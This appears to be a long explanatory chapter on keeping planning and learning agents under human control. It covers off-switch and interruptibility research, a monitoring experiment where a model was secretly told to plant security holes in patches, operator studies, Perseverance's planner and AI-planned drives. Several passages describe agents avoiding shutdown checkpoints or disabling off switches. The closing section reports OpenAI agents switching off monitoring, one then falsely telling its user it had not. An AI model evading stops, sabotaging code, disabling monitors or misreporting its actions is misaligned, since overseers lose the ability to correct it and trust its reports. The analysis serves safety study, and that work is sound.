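Suppose the courier's default is to wait at the gate, with a value of 0. The overseers' penalty is 2 for route A and 0.5 for the path. Route A scores 16 − 2λ and the path 12 − 0.5λ, so the robot takes the path once λ is above 2.67, and waits at the gate once λ reaches 24. Starting from λ = 0, the robot takes route A across the flowers ten times before it switches to the path. After that, λ drifts down with every clean delivery until the robot crosses the flowers again, and it ends up crossing on one delivery in twenty, even though the path is always available. Whenever the harmful action scores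 higher, this method lets the robot do as much harm as the limit allows.

Overman and Bayati prove that among the first n actions, the number of harmful ones is at most

αn + (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is the weight at which the default always wins. For the courier this is 0.05n + 81. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. It requires that the default never does harm, that at least one overseer scores each other action differently from the default, and that the system learns the true outcome every time. Delayed reports add only a fixed number of harmful actions, but a judge who consistently underrates harm can shift the long-run rate by as much as the judge's error.

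The main experiment used 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote three patches, each with a different amount of effort. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to put a security hole in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was the default. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch, and each copy saw only four random files from the project.

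| Setting | Patches deployed with a security hole | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates stay close to the targets, but the benefit is small. At the 5% target, the system solved 43 issues instead of 36 and deployed 15 security holes. The medium-effort patches never contained a hole, so always choosing those would have been safer.

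The controller also learned after each choice whether the patch contained a hole, which a reviewer in practice would be trying to find out. With such feedback and a harmless default, the system can stay near the target without good overseers. In a repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, a single overseer came within about two percentage points of each target. Better overseers should mainly let the system do more useful work at the same rate of harm.

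The method's advantage is clearer when conditions change. The researchers raised the chance of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through a run with a 5% target. In that phase, the rate of deployed holes was 6.1%, against 18.2% for a majority vote among the overseers with an adjustable threshold. In a text adventure game with a target of 10%, ethical violations fell from 30% to 8.2% and the agent kept about three quarters of its reward. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, since it controls a long-run rate and adjusts only in response to observed failures.

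### Why a planner may avoid a stop

A planner that knows about a barrier in front of the flower bed will go round it, as the designer intends. It treats a person who might stop the robot in the same way. Suppose a supervisor stands at a checkpoint two steps along route A, just before the flowers, and halts the robot there with probability q. A halted robot has paid for two steps and delivers nothing, so it ends with −2. Route A is then worth

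16(1 − q) − 2q = 16 − 18q

A detour that avoids the checkpoint but still crosses the flowers takes two more steps and is worth 14. It is the better choice whenever q is above 1/9.

| Chance of a halt | Route A | Detour round the checkpoint | Path round the flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 14.2 | 14 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 12.4 | 14 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 14 | 12 |

Frequent halts won't push the robot onto the path, because the detour always beats the path by two points. Nothing in the reward function concerns the supervisor or the robot's own survival. The robot avoids being halted only because a halted robot earns no delivery reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

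A penalty above 2 for crossing the flowers would make the robot take the path. But supervisors mostly need a stop command for faults that nobody foresaw, so the remedies have to work without a correct reward function, or at least without changing the existing one.

One early proposal was to compensate the robot for being halted. If it receives 18 points when the supervisor halts it, exactly what it would have earned by continuing from there, route A is worth 16 whatever q is, and the robot has no reason to avoid the checkpoint. But the compensation has to be exact. With 20 points, a halted run is worth 18, so the robot does best by getting itself halted.

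### Learning as if no stop will come again

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposed that interruptions should not appear to the agent to be part of its task. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. A robot that learns from experience will associate these shutdowns with being outside, which gives it a reason to stay in and sort.

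"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes that the stop should temporarily change the robot's behaviour without changing the environment. When the supervisor presses the button, the robot follows a separate "interruption policy", such as standing still. A learning method is safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the robot again.

Whether a method passes depends on how it values the next state. Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, updates its estimates with

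Q(s, a) ← (1 − k)Q(s, a) + k[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where k is the learning rate. The "max" takes the best action in the next state, whatever the robot actually did there. At the checkpoint, the best action is to go on, which is worth 18, so route A keeps its value of 16 however often the supervisor halts the robot. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that actually followed. It averages in the forced halts, arrives at 16 − 18q, and learns the detour.

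Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. The world must have finitely many states, the robot must be able to get from any state to any other, and it must keep trying every action in every state. Because of the last condition, the stop command sometimes fails in the proof. If it always worked, the robot might never explore the states beyond it. In one version, the chance of failure after t steps is c/log t, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the command fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller constant makes failures rarer but slows exploration.

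These difficulties arise only if the robot keeps learning during use. A designer who computes the policy in advance can leave the checkpoint out of the model and add the stop button afterwards.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct and the stops are a disturbance. In the courier's case, the reward function is wrong and the stops are justified. A safely interruptible courier heads for the flowers on every delivery, however often the supervisor halts it, and never learns from the stops that anything is wrong. The supervisor keeps control but has to be at the checkpoint every time.

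### Ignoring the off switch and ignoring damage

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to anything that makes an agent's actions differ from its policy's choices, including run-time checks, worn motors and human intervention. It adds one element to the MDP, the probability that action a happens in state s when the policy is π. With this addition, learning methods that reach the same policy in an ordinary MDP can reach different ones.

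The experiments tested four methods in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action the policy would have chosen next | No | Yes |
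| Sarsa, using the action that actually came next | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies (keep whatever policy scores best) | Yes | No |

No method does well in both worlds. An agent that ignores interference with its actions leaves the switch alone but also overlooks damage to itself. Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can avoid this problem by deciding what counts as interference. If the designer treats the whisky's effect as part of how the world responds to the agent's actions, Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky and still ignores the switch. For the courier, the designer would include the barrier at the flower bed in the model but leave out the supervisor at the checkpoint. This works only if the interference depends on the action the policy picked, not on the policy as a whole.

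In a third test, a supervisor inspected the agent's policy before trusting it. The agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality, and both versions had a flaw that gave extra reward. Before a real run, the supervisor simulated the agent and aborted the run if the agent exploited the flaw. Q-learning chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and failed the inspection every time. The form of Sarsa that counts real interruptions chose the simulation, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Each method gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably the best of these, although it received little reward, because the supervisor can see from its failures that the reward function is faulty.

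The proofs cover agents that store a separate value for every state and action, but not agents that use neural networks, as most current ones do. The results still show that a higher score under supervision is not always a good sign.

### The off-switch game

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, a robot can act at once, announce its plan and wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. The robot has a reason to accept a stop because it tries to maximise value for the person but is unsure how good the act is.

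Suppose a robot is considering an act that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for a supervisor who always decides correctly, the act goes ahead only if it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational supervisor, deferring is never worse than acting, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be good or bad.

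If the supervisor is wrong with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 40%. In general, with equal stakes and an act that is more likely good than bad, deferring is worthwhile only if the supervisor's error rate is below the probability that the act is bad. A robot that is 99% sure the act is good will defer only to a supervisor who is wrong less than 1% of the time, and a robot that is completely sure will defer only to a supervisor who is never wrong.

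The kind of error also matters, because only a supervisor who blocks good acts can make deferring worse than acting. The experiments on reading rules found a different error, that people approve faulty specifications too readily. If a supervisor lets through 60% of bad acts but blocks only 10% of good ones, deferring is still worth 5.4 − 2.4 = 3, compared with 2 for acting. If the supervisor approves everything, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting.

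Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a supervisor whose errors become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's belief about the act's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how strongly the supervisor's decision responds to the act's true value. The second term is the expected loss if the supervisor overruled the robot at random. The result is negative when there is too little uncertainty or the supervisor is too erratic. The paper's example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

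The courier at the checkpoint models the supervisor as a random hazard, so it sees no benefit in deferring. Suppose instead that the courier thinks there is a 20% chance that the flowers are worth 30, and that the supervisor will halt it if and only if they are. Going through the checkpoint is then worth 0.8 × 16 − 0.2 × 2 = 12.4. The detour is worth 14 − 0.2 × 30 = 8, and the path is still worth 12. The chance of a halt is 20%, as in the third row of the earlier table, but the courier now goes through the checkpoint.

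This works only if the robot's uncertainty is roughly accurate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the model as a game of incomplete information, in which the person knows the act's value and the robot has only a subjective belief about it, which can be wrong. Suppose the robot puts the chance of a good act at 95% when it is really 60%. It then expects 9 from acting and 9.5 − 10e from deferring, where e is the supervisor's error rate. If the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, the robot expects only 7.5 from deferring, so it acts. At the true 60% chance, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 4.

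Designers can't avoid this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful to people when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when the robot has more actions to choose from. They acknowledge that their game has a single round and that the supervisor's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide what to do.

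### The Oversight Game

In 2025, Overman and Bayati extended the off-switch game to many steps. They leave a trained agent's policy unchanged and add a layer that decides, at each step, whether to "play" (act alone) or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so if the agent plays, its action goes ahead even when the human has chosen to oversee.

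Their main theorem says that if switching from asking to playing in some state does not lower the agent's value, it does not lower the human's value either. It has two conditions. First, the game must be a Markov potential game, which means that a single function Φ tracks both players' incentives. When either player alone changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ does. The two values then have the form

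agent's value = Φ + (a term that depends only on the human's policy)

human's value = Φ + (a term that depends only on the agent's policy)

The second condition, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that the last term doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. Roughly, the human must not benefit from the questions themselves.

In the proof, the human's policy stays the same, so any gain for the agent must come from Φ. The human's value then rises by at least that amount, because the last term never decreases.

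The first condition already contains most of the conclusion. The simplest way to satisfy it is to give both players the same reward, and then anything that helps the agent helps the human by definition. The theorem is more useful as a requirement for designers than as a prediction about agents with objectives of their own. Overman and Bayati also prove a version for rewards that are only nearly the same. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) from a switch that benefits the agent. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 40, so small differences can add up to a large loss.

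They tried the game in a grid world where lava had appeared after the agent's training. Both players learned from a shared reward with penalties of 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, although the overseer only picked random safe moves and did not know the goal. Both players still intervened in about 28% of steps.

In a second experiment, on simulated office and household tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, the agent learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. But a language model played the human, and the researchers had marked the risky points and set the penalties in advance. The results show that two programs can learn to coordinate when someone has already specified the danger, but not how a tired or busy person would respond to the questions.

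The agent in this game has to ask before anyone can overrule it. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes an agent defer when nobody can force it to. A run-time check or a working stop button doesn't depend on the agent's consent, so the theorem isn't a reason to remove either.

Private information further weakens the case for deference. Overman and Bayati cite a 2025 extension of the off-switch game by Garber and colleagues, in which the robot and the human each have information the other lacks. Even a robot whose goals exactly match the human's may then resist shutdown, because it may have evidence the human hasn't seen. This is common for planning agents, which people often use because they can process more information than a supervisor can.

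Another proposal from 2025, by Nayebi, ranks the agent's aims strictly and doesn't rely on uncertainty about what people want. If staying open to a stop ranks above delivery, the courier rejects the detour round the checkpoint whatever the value of q. The designer therefore doesn't have to estimate the supervisor's error rate. But the courier will obey a mistaken halt as readily as a justified one, and somebody still has to define which routes count as avoiding a stop and which are just different ways to the door.

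## Changing goals and priorities during operation

A stop command halts the courier but doesn't change its objective, so the robot sets off for the flowers again on its next delivery. Sometimes the objective has to change, for instance when the householder digs up the flower bed in autumn or when a parcel of medicine matters more than any flower. Miller's priority statements cover such cases only if somebody thought of them in advance. An operator who can adjust priorities during use doesn't need that foresight, but has to choose well under time pressure. Each new setting also gives the planner a specification that may not have been tested before release.

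### Three ways to supervise four vehicles

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people can do this. Thirty participants, nearly all without military experience, each supervised two surveillance aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft, all simulated and unmanned. The vehicles searched an area for ten hidden targets, tracked those they found and destroyed hostile ones when the orders allowed it. Only the operator could identify a target or approve a weapon launch. The operator could request a search of a particular area, but could not choose which vehicle went there.

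A planner assigned the tasks by auction. Each vehicle bid the amount a task would add to the score of its own plan, and the highest bidder got the task. Changing the weights in the score changed the bids, so it could redirect all four vehicles at once.

Ten people worked with a fixed objective that the designers had written. Another ten could select one of five priorities at a time, and the last ten could select any combination.

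| Priority | What the vehicles do when the operator selects it |
|---|---|
| Area coverage | Explore unsearched areas on their own, ignoring the operator's search requests and no longer tracking known targets |
| Search and loiter tasks | Search where the operator asks; the armed aircraft circles at points the operator picks |
| Target tracking | Follow as many known targets as possible |
| Hostile destruction | The armed aircraft goes after hostile targets that another vehicle is tracking |
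| Fuel efficiency | Travel more slowly and refuel less often |

A selected priority had a weight of 1.0 and an unselected one 0.05, so the planner still did low-priority work when it had vehicles to spare. The exception was hostile destruction, which had a weight of 0 unless the operator selected it. At a weight of 0.05, an attack would still slightly raise the score of an idle armed aircraft, so the aircraft would bid for the task and the planner would propose an attack that nobody had asked for. A small positive weight can make attacks a low priority, but it can't express an instruction not to attack without permission. A weight of 0 removes the reason to attack, but it is still weaker than a limit because it doesn't forbid attacking. The approval of each launch was a separate safeguard.

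Clare and colleagues let participants turn priorities on or off but not assign them numbers, because people who start from a given number tend to adjust it too little. The drawback was that participants could not rank the priorities. For example, one instruction in the experiment was to track targets first, save fuel second and destroy hostile targets third. The combination group could give all three the same weight, and the single-priority group could select only one.

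### What the adjustable objective changed

Each participant carried out two 20-minute missions, one with fixed orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes. The changing orders began with a wide search and a ban on attacks and ended with an order to destroy all hostile targets.

The three groups did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so some interfaces may still be better than others.

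The combination group did better on some measures of awareness. They answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other two groups, although one difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). When a message revealed whether an unknown target was hostile or friendly, both groups with an adjustable objective relabelled it correctly more often than the group without one. At two points in the mission with changing orders, the combination group also answered messages faster than the fixed-objective group. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

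The combination group rated their own performance and confidence highest, but they were no more satisfied with the planner's plans than the others. One of them wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

The single-priority group found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders had one main aim. But they changed the objective an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for the combination group, because they had to keep switching to get an acceptable plan. Three of them, and nobody in the other groups, also destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes of the changing mission, when the orders forbade it.

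The planner scheduled attacks only after the operator had selected hostile destruction, and every launch needed approval, so these three people must have both selected that goal and approved the launches. If the interface made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of all three being in this group and about a 9% chance of all three being in the same group, whichever it was. This suggests but does not establish that the interface mattered. Clare and colleagues suspect that the constant switching made mistakes more likely, though they also mention inexperience, training and the design of the system.

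Participants in all three groups found more targets in the mission with changing orders, by 11% overall. That mission began with an order to search, which probably helped. Clare and colleagues also suggest that new orders every five minutes reminded people of their goals. If so, regular reminders may be worth trying before building an adjustable objective.

### When the operator and the score disagree

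Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues that seems to count against adjustable objectives. Six people had up to 15 minutes to plan missions for several unmanned aircraft before take-off. Some of the interfaces let them change the weights on target value, risk, missiles used, distance and mission time. Their instructions encouraged them to get a high target value in little time. By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface that did not let them change the objective.

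This is partly a result of the scoring. A planner that maximises exactly what the experimenters measure will usually outscore a person who also cares about something else. If the courier's operator adds a penalty that sends the robot round the flower bed, its score under the original reward function drops from 16 to 12. The change looks like a mistake only because the original reward function leaves out the flowers. Participants in Forest and colleagues' study confirmed afterwards that they had set their own tolerance for risk and considered more than value and time.

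The experiment shows that control over the weights can move plans away from a stated aim. If only value and time mattered, the participants' caution made their plans worse. But the experiment doesn't show that the plans were worse overall. To test that, the experimenters would have had to decide beforehand how much to penalize the loss of an aircraft, for example, and include this in the score. Participants rated the interface with the most control highest, but this is weak evidence of who was right, and six people are too few to settle the matter.

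This objection applies less to Clare and colleagues' experiment, because its five priorities closely matched the measures of performance and participants knew how they would be judged. That may be why adjusting the objective did no measurable harm. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show how operators cope when the interface has no checkbox for something important.

### A rover that nobody can steer in real time

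Operators of NASA's Perseverance rover can't adjust its priorities as events unfold. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so the rover has already acted on one instruction by the time the next arrives. The operators must therefore state in advance how the rover should adapt to conditions they don't yet know.

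Until October 2023, the rover followed a master sequence with a fixed time for every activity, nap and period of heating. Parjan and Gaines explain in *In OBP We Trust* that operators added generous margins because they couldn't predict how much time or energy activities would take. If a drive finished early, the rover waited. On the earlier rover Curiosity, activities used on average 28% fewer resources than planned.

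The On Board Planner replaced the master sequence. Operators now send a file that lists the activities, the hours in which each may run, and any dependencies between them, such as a photograph that must follow a drive. The file also sets battery limits, including a minimum charge and the charge that must remain when the next plan takes over. The software schedules the activities, the rover's sleep, and the heating its motors and instruments need.

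The planner takes the activities in order of priority, schedules each one if it can find a time that satisfies every constraint, and never changes an earlier choice. This saves computation on a 133 MHz processor that the planner shares with the rest of the flight software, but it can miss good schedules. Suppose an hour-long survey has first priority and can run at any time between 10:00 and 14:00, while an air measurement has second priority and must run between 10:00 and 11:00. If the planner puts the survey at 10:00, there is no room for the measurement, although both would fit if the survey started at 11:00.

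Unlike the weights in Clare and colleagues' experiment, priority here determines which activities get the available time and energy first. The planner never checks whether several minor activities together outweigh a major one, so an operator who moves one activity up the list may displace several others.

The planner makes a new schedule once an hour while the rover is awake, and also when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. If time and energy are left over, it can run activities that the operators have marked as optional. This lets operators specify how to use a surplus without knowing whether there will be one.

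### Handing over control in stages

The team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave the planner authority gradually, an approach Waldram (2025) calls "crawl, walk, run" in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*.

| Stage | What the planner controlled |
|---|---|
| First trial on Mars, 2023 | The rover for about 30 minutes, with dummy activities |
| Second trial | Sleeping, waking, heating and communication periods as well, still with dummy activities |
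| Third trial | A whole Martian day of real activities |
| First release, from 5 October 2023 | Start times in daily operations, but not the order of activities |
| Second release | The order as well, plus longer drives and optional activities |

The trials took place between May and July 2023. More than 150 staff attended training that summer, and in August the team rehearsed the full planning process using a copy of the rover on Earth. For about the first six months, a specialist in the new planner took part in the daily work. Scientists worried about losing control, so the team told them that the software could shift an activity's start time, but scientists still decided what the activity contained and when it was allowed to run.

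Once operators had seen that the planner kept to their constraints, the team mainly aimed to lift the restrictions of the first release. A fixed order was easy to understand but limited what the rover could do with the time and energy it saved. Some abilities stayed off permanently because their benefit did not justify the effort of testing and preparing them. These include a setting for an activity's preferred time and another that lets activities expand to fill spare time, which Parjan and Gaines had still expected in the second release.

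*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025. In an informal analysis of more than 300 of those days, 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the other activities. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) covers a later paper that reports a gain in science productivity of more than 10%. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) also reports much less idle time.

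These are good results, though no second rover covered the same ground using the old method for comparison. If 96% of optional activities fit, the operators' forecasts are probably still too cautious, and many of these activities could have been in the plan from the start. Waldram notes that the model on Earth predicts a lower battery charge than the rover has, which makes it hard to use the energy saved.

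Waldram counted 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system by early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Some came from mismatched power models or from constraints people had entered wrongly, and the team caught far more of the problems on Earth than on Mars. None of the anomalies made the team return to the old method. The daily planning session took 6.5 hours on average, though one of the project's aims was to make five-hour sessions possible.

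### Routes planned by a language model

The On Board Planner schedules the rover's drives. People normally choose the route by placing waypoints on a map, and the rover's AutoNav system steers around obstacles between them. Anthropic describes planning the route as slow, high-stakes work. In 2009, an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

For drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, engineers gave the task to Claude, Anthropic's language model. It used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. The engineers reviewed the path before sending it and, according to the trade publication Payload, made minor changes using images that Claude did not have.

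They also ran the drive commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

The two checks covered different mistakes. A simulation can show that the rover will execute the commands properly, but it can't reveal a hazard missing from its map, which a person with additional images can spot. Checking many variables is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since all of them may be correct even if the rover is on the wrong terrain.

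Two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability. Even if one route in five failed, two in a row would succeed 64% of the time. Engineers estimated that the method halves route-planning time, according to R&D World, but it will save less if people have to check for missing hazards as carefully as they would when drawing the route themselves.

### Satellites whose limits are easier to change than their goals

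Reordering the rover's activities takes only a new file, because its planner computes a schedule from whatever priorities it receives. A policy learned by trial and error is harder to redirect. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes STARS, a US Air Force Research Laboratory project that encountered this problem. Its main example is a hypothetical mission in which satellites inspect another satellite at close range. A neural network chooses how each satellite moves, and a run-time check passes or modifies every action.

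The team had hoped to let operators change the weights on mission goals, such as saving fuel, during the flight. In a separate study, they trained agents over a range of weightings, and the agents' behaviour followed the operator's preferences. But the method was not mature enough for the operators' interface, where operators can only choose among agents the team trained beforehand, such as one that saves fuel and one that is more aggressive.

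The limits are much more flexible than the weights on the goals, which have already shaped the network during training. The limits include a minimum distance from other spacecraft, a speed limit that tightens as the satellite approaches its target, and a minimum battery charge. An operator can rank them by dragging tiles up and down, change their values, or switch some of them off. A new value takes effect immediately because the check acts on each action as it leaves the network.

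As a result, the part of the system that protects the satellite is the easiest part to change. An operator who finds the inspection too slow can't tell the chosen agent that time has become more important, but may be able to relax the speed limit. Relaxing it could be riskier than it looks, because in the STARS training experiments, agents that were not penalized when the check intervened came to depend on it in dangerous states instead of learning to behave safely. If an operator switches off a limit, such an agent may do what the check used to prevent.

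The interface is a prototype, and Hobbs and colleagues left operator studies for later. Nobody has yet shown whether operators adjust these limits sensibly.

### Which settings to expose

Operators should be able to change the things they know more about than the designer, such as which task is urgent today, when it may take place and what can wait. The operators' file for Perseverance is largely a list of such things. The rover's human route planners can also mark keep-out zones on a map for the autonomous driving system, and these are easier to judge than numbers in a formula.

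Changes to low-level technical values, however, can have effects that are hard to foresee. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that engineers changed some of the rover's parameters to prevent abrupt braking. The steering motors then began to report faults on easy ground, because the software had stopped monitoring the motors after their release. Specialists with time to think did not foresee this, so an operator in the middle of a mission is unlikely to do better.

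Operators should be able to combine priorities, since the single-priority interface led to more switching and perhaps to more serious mistakes. Ranking priorities would probably help too, since operators may be told to track first and save fuel second, but Clare and colleagues left this for future work. Each control should also do only one thing. In their experiment, selecting "area coverage" also made the vehicles ignore search requests and abandon known targets, which a user in a hurry could easily forget.

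For any action that needs permission, "off" should mean never, and a separate setting can mean "only if convenient". The courier's operator would then have one control for how many extra steps the robot will take to avoid the flowers and another for keeping it out of the flower bed altogether.

Every added control also requires more testing. Five on/off switches give 32 possible objectives, compared with five when only one switch can be on. A designer can test 32 objectives, but ten switches give 1,024. The Perseverance team left some abilities off because they weren't useful enough to justify the work of testing them, and the same standard applies to controls.

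### Previewing the effect of a change

Clare and colleagues' software let operators compare three schedules side by side: the current one, the planner's proposal and the operator's working version. Each display showed how much of the area the vehicles would search and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would do. An operator could drag an unassigned task into the working version and see what the planner would give up to fit it in. The STARS interface shows the expected paths of several courses of action, each from a different algorithm, and the operator picks one or substitutes a manual plan.

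Both previews show outcomes, which are more useful than a total score when the objective changes, because totals from two different reward functions can't be compared.

A preview should also cover situations beyond the current one. Suppose the operator is considering four penalties for crossing the flowers, and the software computes the courier's behaviour in three gardens. The direct route takes four steps in each garden.

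| Penalty | Way round takes 8 steps | Way round takes 15 steps | No way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |
| 10 | Goes round | Crosses | Crosses |
| 15 | Goes round | Goes round | Crosses |
| 30 | Goes round | Goes round | Stays at the gate |

Behaviour changes only at penalties of 4, 11 and 16. An operator who raises the penalty from 5 to 10 will see no effect and may conclude that the control does little, but raising it from 15 to 17 stops deliveries to the third garden. A preview limited to the first garden would not show this. People in Solomon and colleagues' experiment similarly misjudged updates that they saw only on the original board.

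The preview uses the planner's own model, so it can't show anything the model leaves out. Showing the route on a recent photograph lets the operator look for things missing from the model. The engineers who corrected Claude's route made a similar comparison with images the model had not used.

### When to lock a setting

Some settings should stay locked until somebody has tested them. In August 2025, the Perseverance rover received new driving software that the team hadn't finished testing because engineers had removed some of the wheel motors from the test rover on Earth. The team tested the changes it couldn't disable and kept the other new features switched off until it had finished testing them.

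A lock can also depend on the current orders. In Clare and colleagues' experiment, the ban on attacks was communicated only by text message, and the hostile-destruction setting remained available throughout. Locking that setting until the orders changed would have prevented all three violations. Someone would still have to enter each change of orders correctly, but only once per change, whereas the operators had to remember the ban every time they changed the objective.

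A limit that was active while a policy was being trained should stay on unless someone has tested the agent without it. The designer can also lock plans that are about to start. Perseverance's planner keeps a short "commit window" in which it cannot schedule new activities, because a start time could pass before the planner finishes computing the schedule. An operator's interface could use the same rule to block last-second changes, as long as the stop command always works.

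Locking an agent's limits can also cause problems. When Perseverance landed, its autonomous driving system was not allowed to climb slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit engineers had based on an Earth rover's worst performance in pure sand. This limit worked for nearly all driving on the crater floor, but for two months in 2024, steeper slopes and denser rocks made autonomous driving impossible. Before raising the limit, engineers ran many randomised simulations to check that the change would not reduce overall performance.

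The team has also loosened a check for a single drive. In late 2024, the rover's cameras often failed to measure its movement over featureless ground, which stopped two drives. Maimone and colleagues report that, for the next drive, the planners disabled the usual response to such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover was designed to be able to free itself even after spinning its wheels that far without moving forward. The ground had also been firm on the previous drives. After 26 metres, the rover reached ground with more features, and its measurements returned to normal.

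## Supervising language-model agents given goals and rules in words

A person supervising a language-model agent can change its objective by writing a sentence, whereas the Perseverance rover's operators do so by editing a file. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads its instructions, takes an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and decides what to do next. Its specification is mostly prose, made up of the user's request and written rules from whoever set up the system.

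One of the courier's problems is that nobody told its planner about flowers. A courier that ran on a language model would probably go around flower beds even if nobody mentioned them, because the model has learned from its training text that people care about them. Training supplies many of the shared conventions that somebody had to build into Miller's planners by hand.

The agent can still choose the wrong interpretation of an instruction. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. An empty desktop fits the words, so the request is underspecified in Rani and colleagues' sense, but nobody can show this by calculation. A designer with a reward function and a small model can compute the best policy and compare the agent's behaviour with it, but nobody can compute a best policy from a sentence. When a language-model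 agent does something unwanted, the supervisor has to infer from examples whether the cause was the wording, the agent's interpretation of it or a habit from training.

### Routine instructions read as permission

Two incidents at OpenAI show that ordinary instructions can leave room for an agent to weaken monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent working on a repair on 3 October disabled automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other incident, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent was moving a program to a new setting. It removed the program's connection to a monitoring system to match a reference version, then told the user it had not. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says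 Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that both incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe.

The first agent applied an instruction too widely. Unlike a temporal-logic rule, which specifies the range of steps it applies to, an English instruction usually omits how long it lasts and what it covers because a human listener can work this out. The second agent took its instruction too literally, since an exact copy of a reference without a monitor also lacks one. Better wording might have prevented both mistakes, but the writer would have had to think of monitoring while giving instructions about something else.

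The wording of the instructions doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, so they had noticed the conflict and could have asked. A misread instruction also doesn't explain the false denial. OpenAI suggests the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. Whatever the cause, a monitor the agent can switch off gives less protection than a run-time check it can't reach.

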